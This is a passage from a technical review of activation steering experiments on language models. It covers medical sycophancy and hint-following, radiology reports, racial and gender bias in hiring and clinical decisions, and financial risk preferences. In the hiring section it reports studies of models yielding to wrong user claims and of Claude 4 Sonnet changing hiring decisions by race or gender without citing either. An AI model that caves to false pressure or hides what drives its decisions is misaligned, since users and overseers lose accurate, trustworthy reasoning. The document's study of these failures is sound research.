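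The test used 200 reconstructed hospital discharge summaries. After an ordinary question, such as which department treated the patient, the user insisted on a wrong answer four times, first by contradicting the model, then by claiming to have checked the record, then by claiming to be certain, and finally by citing a doctor named in the record. Each record had three versions of this sequence, for a total of 600 sequences per model.

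The unsteered MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model from Google, gave in during 570 of the 600 sequences. Steering rescued 551 sequences and harmed 12. In Gemma 3 12B, it rescued 487 and harmed 48. A rescue means that the steered model held out longer than the unsteered one, even if it gave in to the third challenge instead of the second, so these counts are not quite the same as corrections and disruptions. The unsteered MedGemma held out through only 30 sequences, too few to show how often steering would spoil good behaviour.

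Still, chance can't explain a split of 551 to 12. But the user was wrong in every sequence, so a model that rejected every challenge would get a perfect score. Tripathi and colleagues ran a second test in which the model's previous answer was wrong and the user asked it to check the record again. The gates did not distinguish this legitimate request from pressure, and MedGemma's hallucination gate opened almost fully, to 0.99 on average. Even so, MedGemma rejected information supported by the record in only two of 100 cases, and Gemma in none. The test did not include a user who knew something the record lacked, such as a doctor who had just moved the patient to another department.

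On ordinary questions, the gates opened only about 2% to 4% of the time, and steered answers had nearly the same wording as unsteered ones. Similar wording is weak evidence of safety, because changing a potassium level from 4.2 to 6.2 alters one character and could lead to the wrong treatment.

The researchers deliberately used a minimal prompt and did not test an instruction such as "Change your answer only if the record supports the change". They compared the steered models with larger ones on ten records. Leading commercial models almost never gave in, so a hospital with access to one may not need the edit.

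Three reviewers compared masked answers in 18 cases drawn from three records and agreed on the better answer every time. The paper does not state how often they chose the steered model's answer. It describes the reviewers as having research experience in AI for healthcare, but they may not treat patients.

### Misleading hints and lost knowledge

Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026), in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, found a clearer trade-off in the larger MedGemma 27B. They gave the model the 1,273 MedQA questions with and without a hint that most of its colleagues believed a particular wrong answer. In 135 cases, the model answered correctly without the hint but gave the suggested wrong answer with it.

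The researchers first suppressed the individual SAE features that changed most with the hint, but this corrected none of these errors. They then took the average difference between activations with and without the hint, and subtracted a multiple of it at one layer. Layer 29, roughly halfway through the model, worked best. They also sorted the cases into two groups by the geometry of their activations and computed a separate direction for each group.

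| | Errors corrected when the hint was present | Correct answers kept when there was no hint |
|---|---|---|
| One direction for all cases | 21.9% | 91.2% |
| A direction for each group | 29.2% | 73.0% |

All four percentages match whole numbers of cases out of 137, close to the reported 135. If the total was 137, the first method corrected 30 errors and lost 12 correct answers, while the second corrected 40 and lost 37. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz call the loss of knowledge a critical barrier to clinical use.

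The first method could also introduce errors. Nobody knows in advance which hints are misleading, so without a gate the edit would run on every question. If the 8.8% loss held more widely, the edit would add 88 errors for every 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly without a hint. The study also leaves out cases in which the model resisted the hint without the edit, so we don't know how many of those the edit would disrupt.

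The researchers derived their steering directions from the same cases they tested them on, and they did not compare steering with telling the model to ignore hints. As in the gated-steering trial, all the hints were wrong, but real colleagues are often right. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz warn that a model steered to discount a physician's input could suppress sound clinical judgement.

### Steering radiology reports

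A radiology report has no single right answer. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) steered three models that write reports from chest X-rays: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. They chose SAE features by how the features affected errors, without first trying to name them.

For each of four layers, the researchers kept about 500 features whose activity differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They then ablated these features one at a time while the model wrote reports for 100 validation cases. They chose to suppress features whose ablation reduced errors and boost those whose ablation increased them. In the final edit, they set the suppressed features to zero, doubled the boosted ones and added a fraction of the resulting change to the model's activations. They set the number of features and the strength of the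 edit using validation cases, then ran the main test once on 3,314 other X-rays, which makes the result more trustworthy than a ranking made on test questions.

The main measure, GREEN, uses a language model to compare each generated report with the radiologist's original. It counts matched findings $M$ and clinically significant errors $E$, such as false findings, missed findings, and findings with the wrong location or severity:

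$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{M}{M + E}$$

Steering raised the average score from 27.7% to 28.8% for RadVLM, from 28.5% to 31.4% for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3% to 24.9% for CheXOne. All three gains were statistically significant. For RadVLM, however, the total number of errors also rose:

| Error in RadVLM's reports | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
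| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| All significant errors, including two minor types | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

The score can rise even when the number of errors rises, because recovering a missed finding both adds a match and removes an error. For example, a report with three matches, three missed findings and two false ones scores 3/8, or 37.5%. If steering recovers one missed finding and adds two false ones, the number of errors rises from five to six, but the score rises to 4/10, or 40%.

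Steering added 1,352 false, misplaced or wrongly graded findings and reduced missed findings by 654. If the three kinds of added error are equally bad, this trade is worthwhile only if a missed finding is at least 2.1 times as bad as one of them. The same edit did better on a second collection of 3,307 X-rays from Indiana University, where it reduced missed findings by 850, added 223 false ones and reduced total errors by 713.

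Many features were on the boost list because ablating them had produced more false findings, so the rise in false findings is surprising. But doubling a feature need not have the opposite effect of ablating it, and the effects of editing single features need not add up when many are edited at once.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the extra false findings mainly to more complete, sometimes repetitive reporting. As evidence, they note that the texts that activate the boosted features include standard phrases about clear lungs. Some false findings in their examples are more serious. For one X-ray with no disease, the unsteered report was correct, but the steered one described fluid around the lung and partial lung collapse. In another example, the steered report correctly mentioned a dialysis catheter that the unsteered report had missed. They do not report having radiologists read the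 steered reports, and they describe GREEN and their other automatic scores as proxies for radiologists' judgement.

### Exam scores, error scores and clinicians' readings

A high exam score is evidence that a model can combine given facts with medical knowledge. The questions already provide the relevant findings from the patient's examination and list the possible actions, so the score doesn't show whether the model would notice a danger or ask for a missing test. PubMedQA is even less like a clinical decision, because its questions are about the findings of research papers.

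An error score such as GREEN covers everything the model wrote and distinguishes missed findings from invented ones. But GREEN gives every significant error the same weight, whether the model missed a collapsed lung or a small patch of scarring. It also treats the original report as complete, so if the steered model mentions an old rib fracture that the radiologist saw but left out, GREEN can count it as a false finding.

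A clinician with the image can tell whether the fracture is real and whether mentioning it would change the patient's care. This review is slower, and two clinicians may disagree. They are also judging a report, and only a clinical trial could show whether patients' care improved.

Even a small review by radiologists would help to interpret the RadVLM result. At the average rates in the main test, 100 steered reports would contain about 34 more false findings and 20 fewer missed ones than the unsteered reports on the same X-rays. The radiologists could check these findings against the images and record whether each would have led to a further scan, a procedure or no action.

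## Removing the influence of race and gender from hiring and clinical decisions

An experimenter can test whether an applicant's race affects a model's hiring decision by giving the model the same résumé twice and changing only the name. The same test works on a patient's note, with the patient described as "African-American" in one copy and "white" in the other.

### What a paired test measures

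Take $n$ pairs of résumés. In $b$ pairs the model interviews only the version with a White-sounding name, and in $c$ pairs only the version with a Black-sounding name. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 such pairs through each of 14 models, using real job postings and greedy decoding. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The later models showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names, of at most 3.0 points, and most also favoured women. With a current model, removing bias from interview decisions will therefore often mean removing an advantage for Black or female applicants.

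The largest of these gaps was in Llama 3.1 8B, where the decision flipped in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The published gap implies that about 2,180 of these flips favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name. Many may have little to do with race, because swapping one White name for another can also change a borderline decision. A trial should measure how often that happens, just as a triage trial should run the unsteered model twice.

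The two versions must also differ only in the intended way. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and the estimates averaged 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. But the male versions also used words like "decisive", and the female versions used words like "empathetic". On 300 résumés with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

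Researchers therefore need to check pairs before using them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), only 55% of the pairs designed to test for a preference for prestigious schools were acceptable, and none of the pairs designed to test for a preference for seniority were.

### Hiring decisions with realistic company details

Karvonen and Marks ran paired tests on 111 real résumés from information technology. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder of the law to a long statement about fairness. In a simple setting, these instructions seemed to work, and the average racial gap stayed below 2 points in the four open models tested.

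The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. All four models now favoured Black applicants, by up to 12 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had also looked fair before, showed gaps of roughly 6 to 9 points. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

Asking the commercial models to reason before they answered removed most of the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but it never mentioned either as a reason, so a recruiter reading its reasons would probably not notice the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people followed the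 recommendations of a moderately biased screening model up to 90% of the time.

To make the edit, Karvonen and Marks took race and gender directions from a separate set of short synthetic scenarios and moved activations to the neutral value at every layer. The table shows the interview rates with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions, and the change in accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | White / Black, no edit | White / Black, with edit | MMLU, in points |
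|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 78.5% / 80.7% | 79.5% / 79.1% | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.3% / 58.6% | 66.9% / 67.1% | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.2% / 85.1% | 86.5% / 86.9% | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% / 45.5% | 33.2% / 32.7% | −0.1 |

The edit also worked when the prompt included details from General Motors and a demand for high selectivity. Across all tests, the average gap stayed below 2.5 points for both race and gender. This is impressive because the directions were made from synthetic text but the edit still worked on longer, messier documents.

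The edit also helped when the résumé had no name. The researchers signalled race by listing membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university (Georgetown or Emory). This produced average gaps of up to 7.6 points, all of which the edit reduced to about 2 points or less. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but a race direction taken from unrelated text would be unlikely to remove a preference based on prestige alone.

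This test matters because deleting names does not make a résumé anonymous. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually infer an applicant's ethnicity from the languages listed on an anonymised résumé and gender from the activities.

### What the small gaps leave out

The edit closed the gap in different ways in different models. In Mistral, it lowered the interview rate for Black applicants by almost 13 percentage points, to about the rate for White applicants. In Gemma 3 12B, it raised both groups' rates well above the higher of the two original rates, so the overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But equal treatment did not require raising both groups' rates, and the increase would matter to an employer with a fixed number of interview slots.

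Gaps in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. After the edit, Mistral favoured White applicants by 3.2 and 1.8 points under two of the four instructions, and Black applicants by 0.9 and 1.8 points under the other two. These gaps average 0.6 points when direction is counted, but their average size is 1.9 points, which is still far below the 11.6 points without the edit.

For gender in Gemma 3 12B, hardly any improvement remains. The typical size of the gap was 2.6 points before the edit and 2.3 after. The edited model favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another. Each of these figures comes from about 222 pairs, so a gap of 5.4 points means that 12 more pairs favoured women than men, and some of the variation is probably noise. But an employer will use only one prompt, so the gap under that prompt matters more than the average across the four.

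The anti-bias instructions stayed in the prompt during steering, so the trial compares instructions alone with instructions plus steering and doesn't show what steering would do alone. Karvonen and Marks also report no control with random directions. Testing a few random affine edits of the same size would have made the result much stronger, because any edit that makes a model less sensitive to its input could shrink a gap between groups.

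### A feature for Black identity in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace used their feature for Black patients, which also responded to cocaine and gunshot wounds, to test whether two Gemma 2 models associated race with violence. They gave the models summaries of 500 hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Boosting the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model and by 80 points in the 9-billion-parameter one. Boosting a feature for white identity lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. The models named the patient's race when told to, but none of the explanations they then gave mentioned it.

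The experiment shows that boosting the feature can make the model expect violence. It is weaker evidence that the patient's race has this effect, because the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, and boosting it may add some of that content directly. The comparison with the white feature doesn't rule this out, since Ahsan and Wallace had to take that feature from a later layer. A simpler check would be to write each race into the summaries and ask the same question without changing the activations.

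They next asked the models to invent patients with a given condition, 500 times per condition, and counted how many were Black.

| Condition | No change | Anti-bias instruction | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation reduced the share more than the instruction did for all three conditions. The right target is the share among real patients, which differs between conditions. Ahsan and Wallace instead treat a lower share as better, which is reasonable when the starting point is 99%. They also rebuilt the activations from the SAE without testing the effect of rebuilding separately, so it could account for part of the drop.

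### Realistic clinical decisions

After studying how race is written into fictional patients' descriptions, a task about race, Ahsan and Wallace turned to decisions about individual patients. In three tasks, the model used a hospital note to judge whether a patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or uterine fibroids. In the fourth, from the Q-Pain dataset, it decided whether to give a patient pain medication. The researchers made a Black and a white version of each case and compared the difference between the yes and no logits across the two versions.

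Before any edit, the two versions differed by 0.15 to 0.51 on average, and all were statistically significant differences. These effects are modest. A shift of 0.15 moves a probability of 50% to about 54%, and 0.51 moves it to about 62%. The paper doesn't report how many decisions changed.

Ablating the race features, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, changed the yes/no logit difference by between 0.01% and 2.9%. Even a perfect edit could change this total only slightly. If the logit difference is 5 points in favour of "no" and race accounts for 0.2 of them, removing the influence of race entirely would change the total by 4%. The racial gap itself is more informative. It shrank by 0.05 for fibroids, about a tenth of the original gap, and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension, about a sixth. It did not change in the other three tests.

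An instruction in the prompt not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, it overcorrected, and the model leaned towards "yes" for white patients. The instruction clearly worked better than the edit on these tasks, the reverse of the result in hiring.

### Why the edit worked in hiring and not on clinical notes

The two trials differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

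| | Hiring | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| What was edited | One direction for race and one for gender | Seven or nine SAE features |
| New value | Midpoint between the groups | Zero |
| Layers | All | One in the middle, or five |
| Model size, in billions of parameters | 12 to 27 | 2 and 9 |
| Anti-bias instruction during the edit | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Interview decisions | Yes/no logit difference |

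Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with clinical facts in realistic notes, so that no edit can remove race without damaging those facts. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), which they wrote with colleagues, offers some support. In the activations of OLMo-7B, another open model, the patient's gender was highly localised, while race was spread more widely. If entanglement is the problem, an edit to gender should work better on clinical notes than an edit to race, which would be easy to test. But entanglement can't be total, since the written instruction reduced the gap on the same notes.

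The edit may have missed most of the information about race. A difference of averages includes whatever separates the two groups, labelled or not, while a short list of features with "race" or "ethnicity" in their labels leaves out any feature that carries the same information under another name. One feature could still be enough to change the invented patients, because the outcome there was the word "Black" itself.

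Setting features to zero also treats the two versions of a note differently, since it can remove the signal for "African-American" while leaving the one for "white" in place. Ahsan and Wallace found no middle-layer feature specific to white people; the candidates also responded to phrases like "white blood cell". The affine edit moves both versions to the same point. This difference between the methods is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some of the ablated features responded to any mention of ethnicity.

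The evidence on layers is mixed. Ablating features in five layers worked no better than ablating them in one, but all five were at or just past the middle of the model, and earlier layers may already have used the patient's race to interpret the rest of the note. Model size seems less important, because in another study, described below, an edit at a single layer reduced racial bias in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

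An experimenter could separate these explanations by running both kinds of edit on both tasks in the same models, with and without the anti-bias instruction. Each model would first have to show a clear racial gap on both tasks.

| If the gap closes | The likely reason for the contrast is |
|---|---|
| On both tasks with the direction, on neither with the features | The features miss much of the information about race |
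| With the midpoint but not with zero, along the same direction | The neutral value |
| With the same edit at all layers but not at one | The number of layers |
| In the large models but not in the small ones | Model size |
| On résumés but not on notes, whatever the edit | Entanglement, or something else about the clinical task |

The last result would need a follow-up to test whether race and clinical facts are entangled. If they are, edits strong enough to close the gap should also make the model worse at answering questions unrelated to race about the same notes.

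### A new prompt template can break the edit

Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied the small Gemma model in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They had models decide on invented university and job applicants whose names suggested one of four racial groups. They looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that together carry the applicant's race. They trained it so that copying this part of the activation from one applicant to another would change the decision just as swapping the names would. With the best subspaces, copying gave the same decision as a real name swap in about 85% of test cases.

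To remove bias, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the decisions on the four versions of each application, which can range from 0 to 50. The edit reduced bias from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring. Written instructions against discrimination either increased bias or made Gemma reject almost every applicant.

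Editing a subspace trained on admissions also reduced bias in hiring, from 7.3 to 2.7. But when the researchers presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the edit lowered the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The bias score also fell, from 9.5 to 3.1, so that score alone would have made the transfer look successful. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the edit reduced bias a lot, but so did replacing the whole activation with an average, which suggests that the reduction did not depend on targeting the race subspace.

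*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) also found that race vectors learned on one task reduced bias on another in most settings. The vectors that reduced bias the most also lowered accuracy the most.

Karvonen and Marks chose synthetic training data partly because of Nguyen and Tan's result. Karvonen and Marks's edit still worked when the format changed, possibly because it was much narrower. Nguyen and Tan's subspace had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Gemma's activations. Deleting 500 random dimensions would typically remove a component about half as long as the activation, since $\sqrt{500/2048} \approx 0.49$. In the original tasks, this made the model reject every applicant. An edit that large can easily do damage when the prompt changes. Whatever the reason, an employer who rewrites the prompt should repeat the paired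 test and also check the acceptance rate.

### Equal decisions from unequal representations

A model can also treat two groups equally while representing them differently. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction for expertise from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites. On a version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring task, adding the direction raised Gemma 2 2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. In Gemma 2 9B, adding it had no effect, and subtracting it lowered the rate from 78% to 53%.

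The applicants' positions along this direction varied with race and gender, yet hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases that might surface later, such as after further training. That is possible, but their steering edits may have been much larger than the differences between groups. A better test would move each applicant along the direction by exactly the difference between the groups and count how many decisions change. The direction also matches Llama 3 8B's decisions poorly, since the applicants the model rejected often scored higher for expertise than those it accepted.

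### What alignment training adds

Much of the demographic effect in hiring seems to arise late in a model's training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms. The models chose between two applicants with different qualifications for jobs in 177 occupations. Alignment training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black applicants by 413%, and the penalty for disabled applicants by 152%.

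Those percentages are measured against earlier versions that hardly responded to anything in a résumé. Alignment training also increased the weight of qualifications by 235% to 352%, so relative to qualifications, gender and race gained only moderately in influence, and disability lost some. Even so, the aligned models selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men, Black applicants 8% more often than White ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than others.

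An edit to race and gender directions may leave the penalty for disability unchanged, so a trial should also test attributes that the edit does not target. An employer should repeat the paired test after every update, even if the model's name stays the same, because further training can change how strongly a model responds to race.

### Equal rates and correct decisions

Gemma got a perfect bias score of zero on both tasks when given Nguyen and Tan's instruction about affirmative action, because it rejected every applicant. Checking the overall acceptance rate would catch this failure but miss subtler ones.

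Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are well qualified. One model interviews those 30, and another picks 30 by résumé length. Both ignore the name on the résumé, so both have a gap of zero, a flip rate of zero and an acceptance rate of 30%. If length is unrelated to ability, about 21 of the second model's 30 interviews go to applicants who aren't well qualified. A third model might reverse its decision on 20 résumés when the name changes, 10 in each direction. Its gap is also zero, although the name decides the outcome for one applicant in five.

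The hiring trial has no standard for who deserved an interview, so it can't show whether the extra applicants that Gemma 3 12B accepted after the edit were good ones. The model's small loss on MMLU is only indirect evidence about its hiring decisions, because exam questions don't test how well a model compares résumés.

Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that could fill this gap. In simplified form, the odds that a model prefers applicant $i$ to applicant $j$ are

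$$\log \frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{choose } j)} = \beta\,(\text{race}_i - \text{race}_j) + \delta\,(\text{qualifications}_i - \text{qualifications}_j)$$

A successful edit would bring $\beta$ close to zero and leave $\delta$ about the same. If both shrink, the edit has made the model less sensitive to its inputs in general. Easy cases would also help. Fuentes and Mueller paired a résumé from the right profession with one from an unrelated field, and an edited model should still prefer the first, whatever name is on it.

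### When race may matter clinically

Demographic parity requires a model to say "yes" equally often for every group. Ahsan and Wallace reject this goal because, in medicine, enforcing it could make a model ignore relevant clinical facts that are more common in one group. They chose tasks where they believe race should not affect the answer.

Removing the influence of race and gender is clearly right for decisions about pain medication. Every patient in the test cases should receive the medication, so any refusal is an error, and unequal refusal rates are also unjust. An experimenter can use these cases to check fairness and correctness together.

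The fibroid task is harder to judge. Fibroids are more common in Black patients, and the prompt asked whether the patient was "at risk". Ahsan and Wallace argue that the model should look for evidence in the patient's history and not rely on how common a disease is in a group. But a doctor who estimates risk from an incomplete note might reasonably use both. The gap of 0.51 in the logit difference means the model gave Black patients $e^{0.51} \approx 1.7$ times the odds of a "yes". If fibroids were that much more likely in Black patients with otherwise identical notes, removing the gap would make the estimates worse.

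Physicians should therefore decide for each task, before the trial, whether race may affect the answer and by how much. This depends on how the question is worded. The answer to "Does this note contain evidence of fibroids?" should be the same for both versions of a note, but the answer to "How likely is this patient to have fibroids?" may differ. An experimenter who asks both questions can check that an edit removes the racial gap in answers to the first without moving answers to the second away from the true rates.

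## Shifting risk preferences in financial decisions

No expert can decide how much risk an investor should want to take, whereas physicians can decide whether a patient's race should affect a diagnosis. A retired teacher with all her savings in government bonds and a young engineer with everything in shares may both be choosing well. An experimenter who steers a model to be more cautious with money therefore usually has no correct answers to compare its choices against. The experimenter has to check instead whether the choices move by the intended amount, whether a stronger edit moves them further, and whether the model's beliefs stay the same.

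### Preferences and beliefs

A textbook formula shows what an intended amount could be. An investor who divides money between shares and a safe asset should put this fraction in shares:

$$w = \frac{m}{\gamma \sigma^2}$$

Here $m$ is how much more the investor expects shares to return than the safe asset, $\sigma$ is the volatility of shares, and $\gamma$ is the investor's risk aversion. With $m = 4\%$ and $\sigma = 20\%$, an investor with $\gamma = 2$ puts 50% in shares, and one with $\gamma = 4$ puts in 25%. An edit meant to double a model's risk aversion should therefore halve the percentage it puts in shares. Risk aversion corresponds to the implied cost ratio in triage.

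The fraction also drops to 25% if $\gamma$ stays at 2 and the expected extra return falls to 2%. An edit that lowered the model's expected return on shares would thus produce the same portfolio as one that raised its risk aversion. The experimenter can tell the two edits apart by asking the steered model to forecast returns and volatility.

### A share fund or Treasuries

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 9B choose between a fund tracking the S&P 500 share index and US government bonds (Treasuries). The model had to answer 1 for the fund or 2 for Treasuries, and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer.

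To find a feature for risk aversion, they had a GPT model write short phrases about 46 financial topics. They assigned SAE features to the topics on which the features were most active and most selective, then used Neuronpedia's labels to help choose among the features for risk aversion. The chosen feature is labeled "avoidance and caution in various contexts". The label isn't specific to money, so steering with this feature may change caution in general.

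The researchers added the feature's direction at every token. The probability of Treasuries rose smoothly as they increased the strength. Instructions to be "10%" or "20%" more risk-averse also raised it, but in jumps. The jumps remained with smaller percentages and also appeared in OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. Strengths calibrated on one wording of the question had nearly the same effect on two other wordings.

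The smooth curve is partly a product of how the researchers set the strength. They first measured $g$, the rate at which the log-odds of the safe answer change with strength near zero. To move the probability from $p_0$ to a target $\pi$, they then used

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{logit}(\pi) - \text{logit}(p_0)}{g}$$

where logit converts a probability to log-odds. Equal steps on their scale therefore aim at equal steps in probability. Many directions unrelated to risk would probably also give a smooth curve after this calibration, and Chen and colleagues report no control with random or unrelated features.

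The safe choice was option 2 in every version of the investment question, so an edit that favoured the answer "2" would have looked like caution. The test also doesn't measure how much of a portfolio the model would put in Treasuries, because a 70% probability of answering "Treasuries" is not a 70% allocation.

### Concept leakage

Chen and colleagues argue that a prompt about risk aversion also changes other concepts, an effect they call concept leakage. They compared feature activations with and without an instruction to be 100% more risk-averse and added up the changes within each topic. Risk aversion rose most, but topics such as passive investing and beta (how closely an investment follows the market) also changed. The largest of these other changes was about half the size of the change in risk aversion.

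Some of this may not be leakage, since a more risk-averse person will also think more about market swings. The comparison with steering is also incomplete. The paper states that steering changes other features much less, but its charts show topic changes only for prompts. At the edited layer, steering one feature leaves the others nearly unchanged almost by construction. Leakage would more likely appear in later layers, as the model processes the edit.

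A second test used decisions that risk aversion should not affect. The model chose between two equally risky projects, one worth \$12 million and the other \$7 million. It also had to say whether bond prices rise or fall when interest rates rise (they fall). Feature steering never changed the model's correct answer to either question. Prompting sometimes did, and a strong enough instruction to be risk-averse made the model choose the \$7 million project.

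This is the best evidence that the edit is more selective than the prompt. It is also some evidence that the edit doesn't simply push the model towards answering "2", because the correct project was option 1. But two easy questions can't rule out leakage, since the edit could disturb the model considerably without changing an answer that had a large lead. Questions that the model only just gets right would be a harder test, as would asking it to forecast share returns. The prompt's "20% more risk-averse" is also vague. Stating how much worse a loss is than an equal gain would give the model a definite trade-off.

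### Checking dose and consistency

Suppose an experimenter steers a model towards caution at five strengths and asks it three equivalent questions. Question B rewords question A, and question C swaps A's two options. The table gives invented probabilities that the model makes the safe choice.

| Strength | Question A | Question B | Question C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 20% | 15% | 50% | 28% |
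| −1 | 30% | 25% | 48% | 34% |
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 45% | 43% |
| 1 | 60% | 62% | 41% | 54% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 44% | 59% |

The five steering strengths can be compared in ten pairs for each question. A pair is in the expected order if the higher strength gives the higher probability. This was true of all 10 pairs in question A, 9 in B and 1 in C, or 20 of 30 overall. The average probability across the questions rises with each increase in strength, so it doesn't reveal the failure in C. That failure suggests that the edit mostly favours the second option. The spread between questions also grows, from 5 points without steering to 31 points at strength 2.

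A model's response to a small edit is usually close to linear, so about half of all random directions would put the answers to question A in the expected order. The 1-in-120 chance that five random numbers would fall in that order is therefore the wrong comparison. The experimenter should run the same check on random directions and compare the size of the effect as well as its order.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows why order isn't enough. Gemma labelled 2.1 million news alerts as good or bad for a company's shares, while the researchers either steered a feature for positive sentiment or asked the model to be more or less optimistic. The strengths of the two methods are on different scales.

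| Strength | Labelled good, feature steering | Labelled good, prompting |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| −50 | 61.6% | 0.2% |
| −30 | 64.2% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 30 | 70.2% | 84.8% |
| 50 | 72.0% | 83.2% |
| 100 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

Feature steering put all 21 pairs in the expected order, and prompting put 19 in that order. However, every prompt that asked for less optimism made the model call almost all the news bad.

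Optimism about news is a belief, so it can be checked against what happened. Steering the model to be less optimistic raised the Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of a trading strategy from 4.24 to 4.51. The researchers tried all the steering strengths on the same ten years of data, so some of this gain may be luck. They also don't compare steering with the simpler change of counting news as good only when the model's probability for that label passes a higher cutoff.

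### Bitcoin's share of a portfolio

Wu (2026), in *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, used random controls and measured an amount that an investor would recognise. Wu ran 60 prompts through Gemma 3 27B and looked for the SAE feature that best separated the 15 about Bitcoin from the rest. This feature was inactive on all the other prompts, including those about cryptocurrency in general. On 95 new prompts, it was active on all 45 about Bitcoin and, weakly, on 3 of the other 50.

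Wu then had the model divide a budget among nine assets for 324 invented investors, who differed in traits such as risk tolerance and time horizon. The steering strength of 400 was close to the feature's usual peak activation on text about Bitcoin.

| | Feature suppressed | No steering | Feature amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share in Bitcoin | 3.9% | 8.5% | 13.7% |
| Average share in all crypto | 16.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |
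| Low-risk investors with over 15% in crypto | 9 of 108 | 33 of 108 | 46 of 108 |

Amplifying the feature raised Bitcoin's share for 182 investors and lowered it for 14. The effect was larger than that of any of 50 random features, so $p$ is about 0.02. Total crypto holdings hardly rose, so the edit mainly changed which cryptocurrency the model recommended rather than how much risk it recommended. Even so, the number of low-risk investors with over 15% in crypto rose by 13.

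It is less clear that the edit made the model value Bitcoin's properties. Wu also offered the model unnamed assets, some described like Bitcoin (scarce, volatile, with no government backing) and others like cash or gold. Amplification narrowed the Bitcoin-like asset's average deficit from 7.45 to 5.90 points on a log-probability scale. As a control, Wu used pairs with no Bitcoin-like asset, such as gold against Treasuries. Their scores moved the opposite way, and Wu took this as a sign that the effect was specific to Bitcoin-like assets. But the control score fell from 5.52 to 3.09, so both kinds of pair moved towards zero, as they would if the edit merely made the model less decisive.

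When the assets were named, Bitcoin went from losing on average to winning all seven comparisons, and its lead kept growing as steering strength increased. General indecision can't explain this. The feature clearly makes the model favour Bitcoin by name, but the evidence that it makes the model favour Bitcoin's properties is weak.

The effect also depended on the question. Amplification increased the model's preference for Bitcoin most when Wu asked about a safe asset. It slightly reduced that preference when the question was about investment or a crisis, where the unsteered model already preferred Bitcoin. The method did not work on every model. Gemma 3 12B had a similarly selective Bitcoin feature, but 38% of random features had a larger effect when used for steering.

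### Where the model reads a fact and where it decides

Financial decisions often depend on one paragraph in a very long document. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) took material from the annual reports of 12 companies and inserted a risk, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. It compared the model's judgement with its average judgement when neutral text filled the same space. It then added unrelated text to lengthen the document from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

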